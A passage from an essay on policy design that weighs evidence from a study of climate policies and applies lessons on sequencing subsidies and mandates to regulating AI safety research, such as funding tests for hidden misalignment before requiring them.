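The more than 1,400 policies outside the 63 did not necessarily fail, because the method could detect only falls in emissions of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the sector. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London objects that the method misses thousands of smaller efforts and their combined effect. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics points out that it does not count Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act as a success, because the act created the country's system of carbon budgets but caused no sudden drop. Moritz Schwarz, one of the researchers, acknowledged in a presentation for VIDC, a Vienna institute, that the method has trouble with long-term trends.

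Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, looked for gradual effects rather than sudden ones. They estimate that 3,917 policies in 43 countries prevented 27.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2000 and 2022. Stechemesser and colleagues estimate that the sudden falls they found account for only 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes.

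Some matches between falls and policies may also be coincidences. The database contains roughly nine policies for each sector in each country, or about one every three years, so a search within two years of a fall would often find one by chance. This is less of a problem for the British carbon price, which other researchers have studied in detail, than for policies with no other evidence behind them.

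The 70% figure also doesn't show that combinations work better. If governments usually have several policies in force, most successes will involve several policies even if combining them adds nothing. The larger falls under mixes are better evidence, but governments that adopt many policies may also enforce each one more seriously. Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out one policy producing most of a mix's effect.

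Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found that emissions per dollar of output fell faster in countries that specialised in certain types of instrument. This can be consistent with the case for combinations, because they count taxes and subsidies as the same type. Estonia, one of their examples of specialisation, used carbon taxes together with subsidies for renewable energy and electric cars.

For AI, the study's main limitation is that it measured emissions, not invention. Many of the subsidies helped people buy or run clean equipment that already existed. The results therefore provide some support for combining penalties with payments for using known safeguards, but little evidence about grants for discovering new ones.

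### Should rewards come first?

A government that plans to use both instruments can introduce them one at a time. Schnitzer and Wagner (2024) argue in *The Best Climate Policy Puts Carrots Before Sticks* that rewards should come first, so that people see benefits before costs. German subsidies helped solar manufacturers gain experience and cut their prices. Once a clean product is cheap, a tax or ban on the dirty one hurts less. Companies that make the clean product also have a reason to support that law.

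*Prohibitions, Mandates and Rewards* gives New York City's plan to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan as an example of introducing policies in the wrong order. The charge would have funded public transport, but drivers would have paid before the improvements arrived, and the governor abandoned the plan in 2024. The state introduced a lower charge in January 2025, so the order made the policy harder to pass but not impossible.

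Schnitzer and Wagner's own account of LED light bulbs begins with a penalty, an American law that set efficiency standards for bulbs in 2007. The law survived attempts to repeal it while LEDs became better and cheaper. Rewards can create supporters, but those supporters can't always protect the rewards. Schnitzer and Wagner described American clean energy subsidies as wildly popular, but less than a year later Congress voted to end the tax credit for electric cars and cut back those for wind and solar power.

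The opposite worry is that companies get used to being paid and resist any duty that replaces the payment. Jaffe and colleagues explain that subsidies are politically durable because a few companies gain a lot while the cost is spread across all taxpayers. They warn that this can make bad programmes hard to stop.

How much a grant adds to this resistance depends on its size. With a $6 million grant, the developer breaks even on the $10 million study. If the government replaced the grant with an order to do similar studies every year without payment, each study would cost the developer $6 million, the same as if it had never received a grant. With an $8 million grant, the developer makes $2 million on each study, so the same change would cost it $8 million per study and give it more reason to lobby against the order.

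A good grant can also reduce resistance to the later duty by making compliance cheaper. A duty to detect the dangerous behaviour could cost each developer $10 million in research before anyone has done the study, but only $500,000 once the method is public.

### The order for AI

Arbel favours rewards partly because they are easier to pass in the United States, but the technical case for starting with them is stronger. A regulator can't order developers to use a reliable test for hidden misalignment until somebody invents one. Research also has to show which safety scores measure something other than a model's general ability.

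Arbel adds that practices developed with public support could influence the courts before a legislature acts. If several developers adopted a subsidised detection method, a victim suing for negligence could argue that a developer that didn't use it had failed to take reasonable care. Developers that received no subsidy would then also have a reason to use the method.

This reasoning doesn't justify delaying every duty. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Peter Barbrook-Johnson of Oxford University recommends investing while a sector's clean technology is young, and using prices and bans more once it has matured. AI safety includes work at both stages. Developers can already test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a government could require those tests now while it pays for research on hidden misalignment.

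Waiting can also hold back the less mature work, because companies may do little research of their own until they expect a law, as happened with scrubbers. A government could try to avoid this by funding research now and setting a date for a duty to begin. Jaffe and colleagues doubt that governments can make such promises credible, and the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI gives developers a recent reason to share that doubt.

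A law could make the duty begin once independent testers confirm that a method works, rather than on a fixed date. Developers could then plan for a requirement they knew was technically possible. But if using the method were expensive, a developer with a grant to invent it would have a reason to work slowly or report disappointing results. The government would therefore need to fund universities or a public institute to work on the same problem, and give them enough access to developers' models to test the method themselves.
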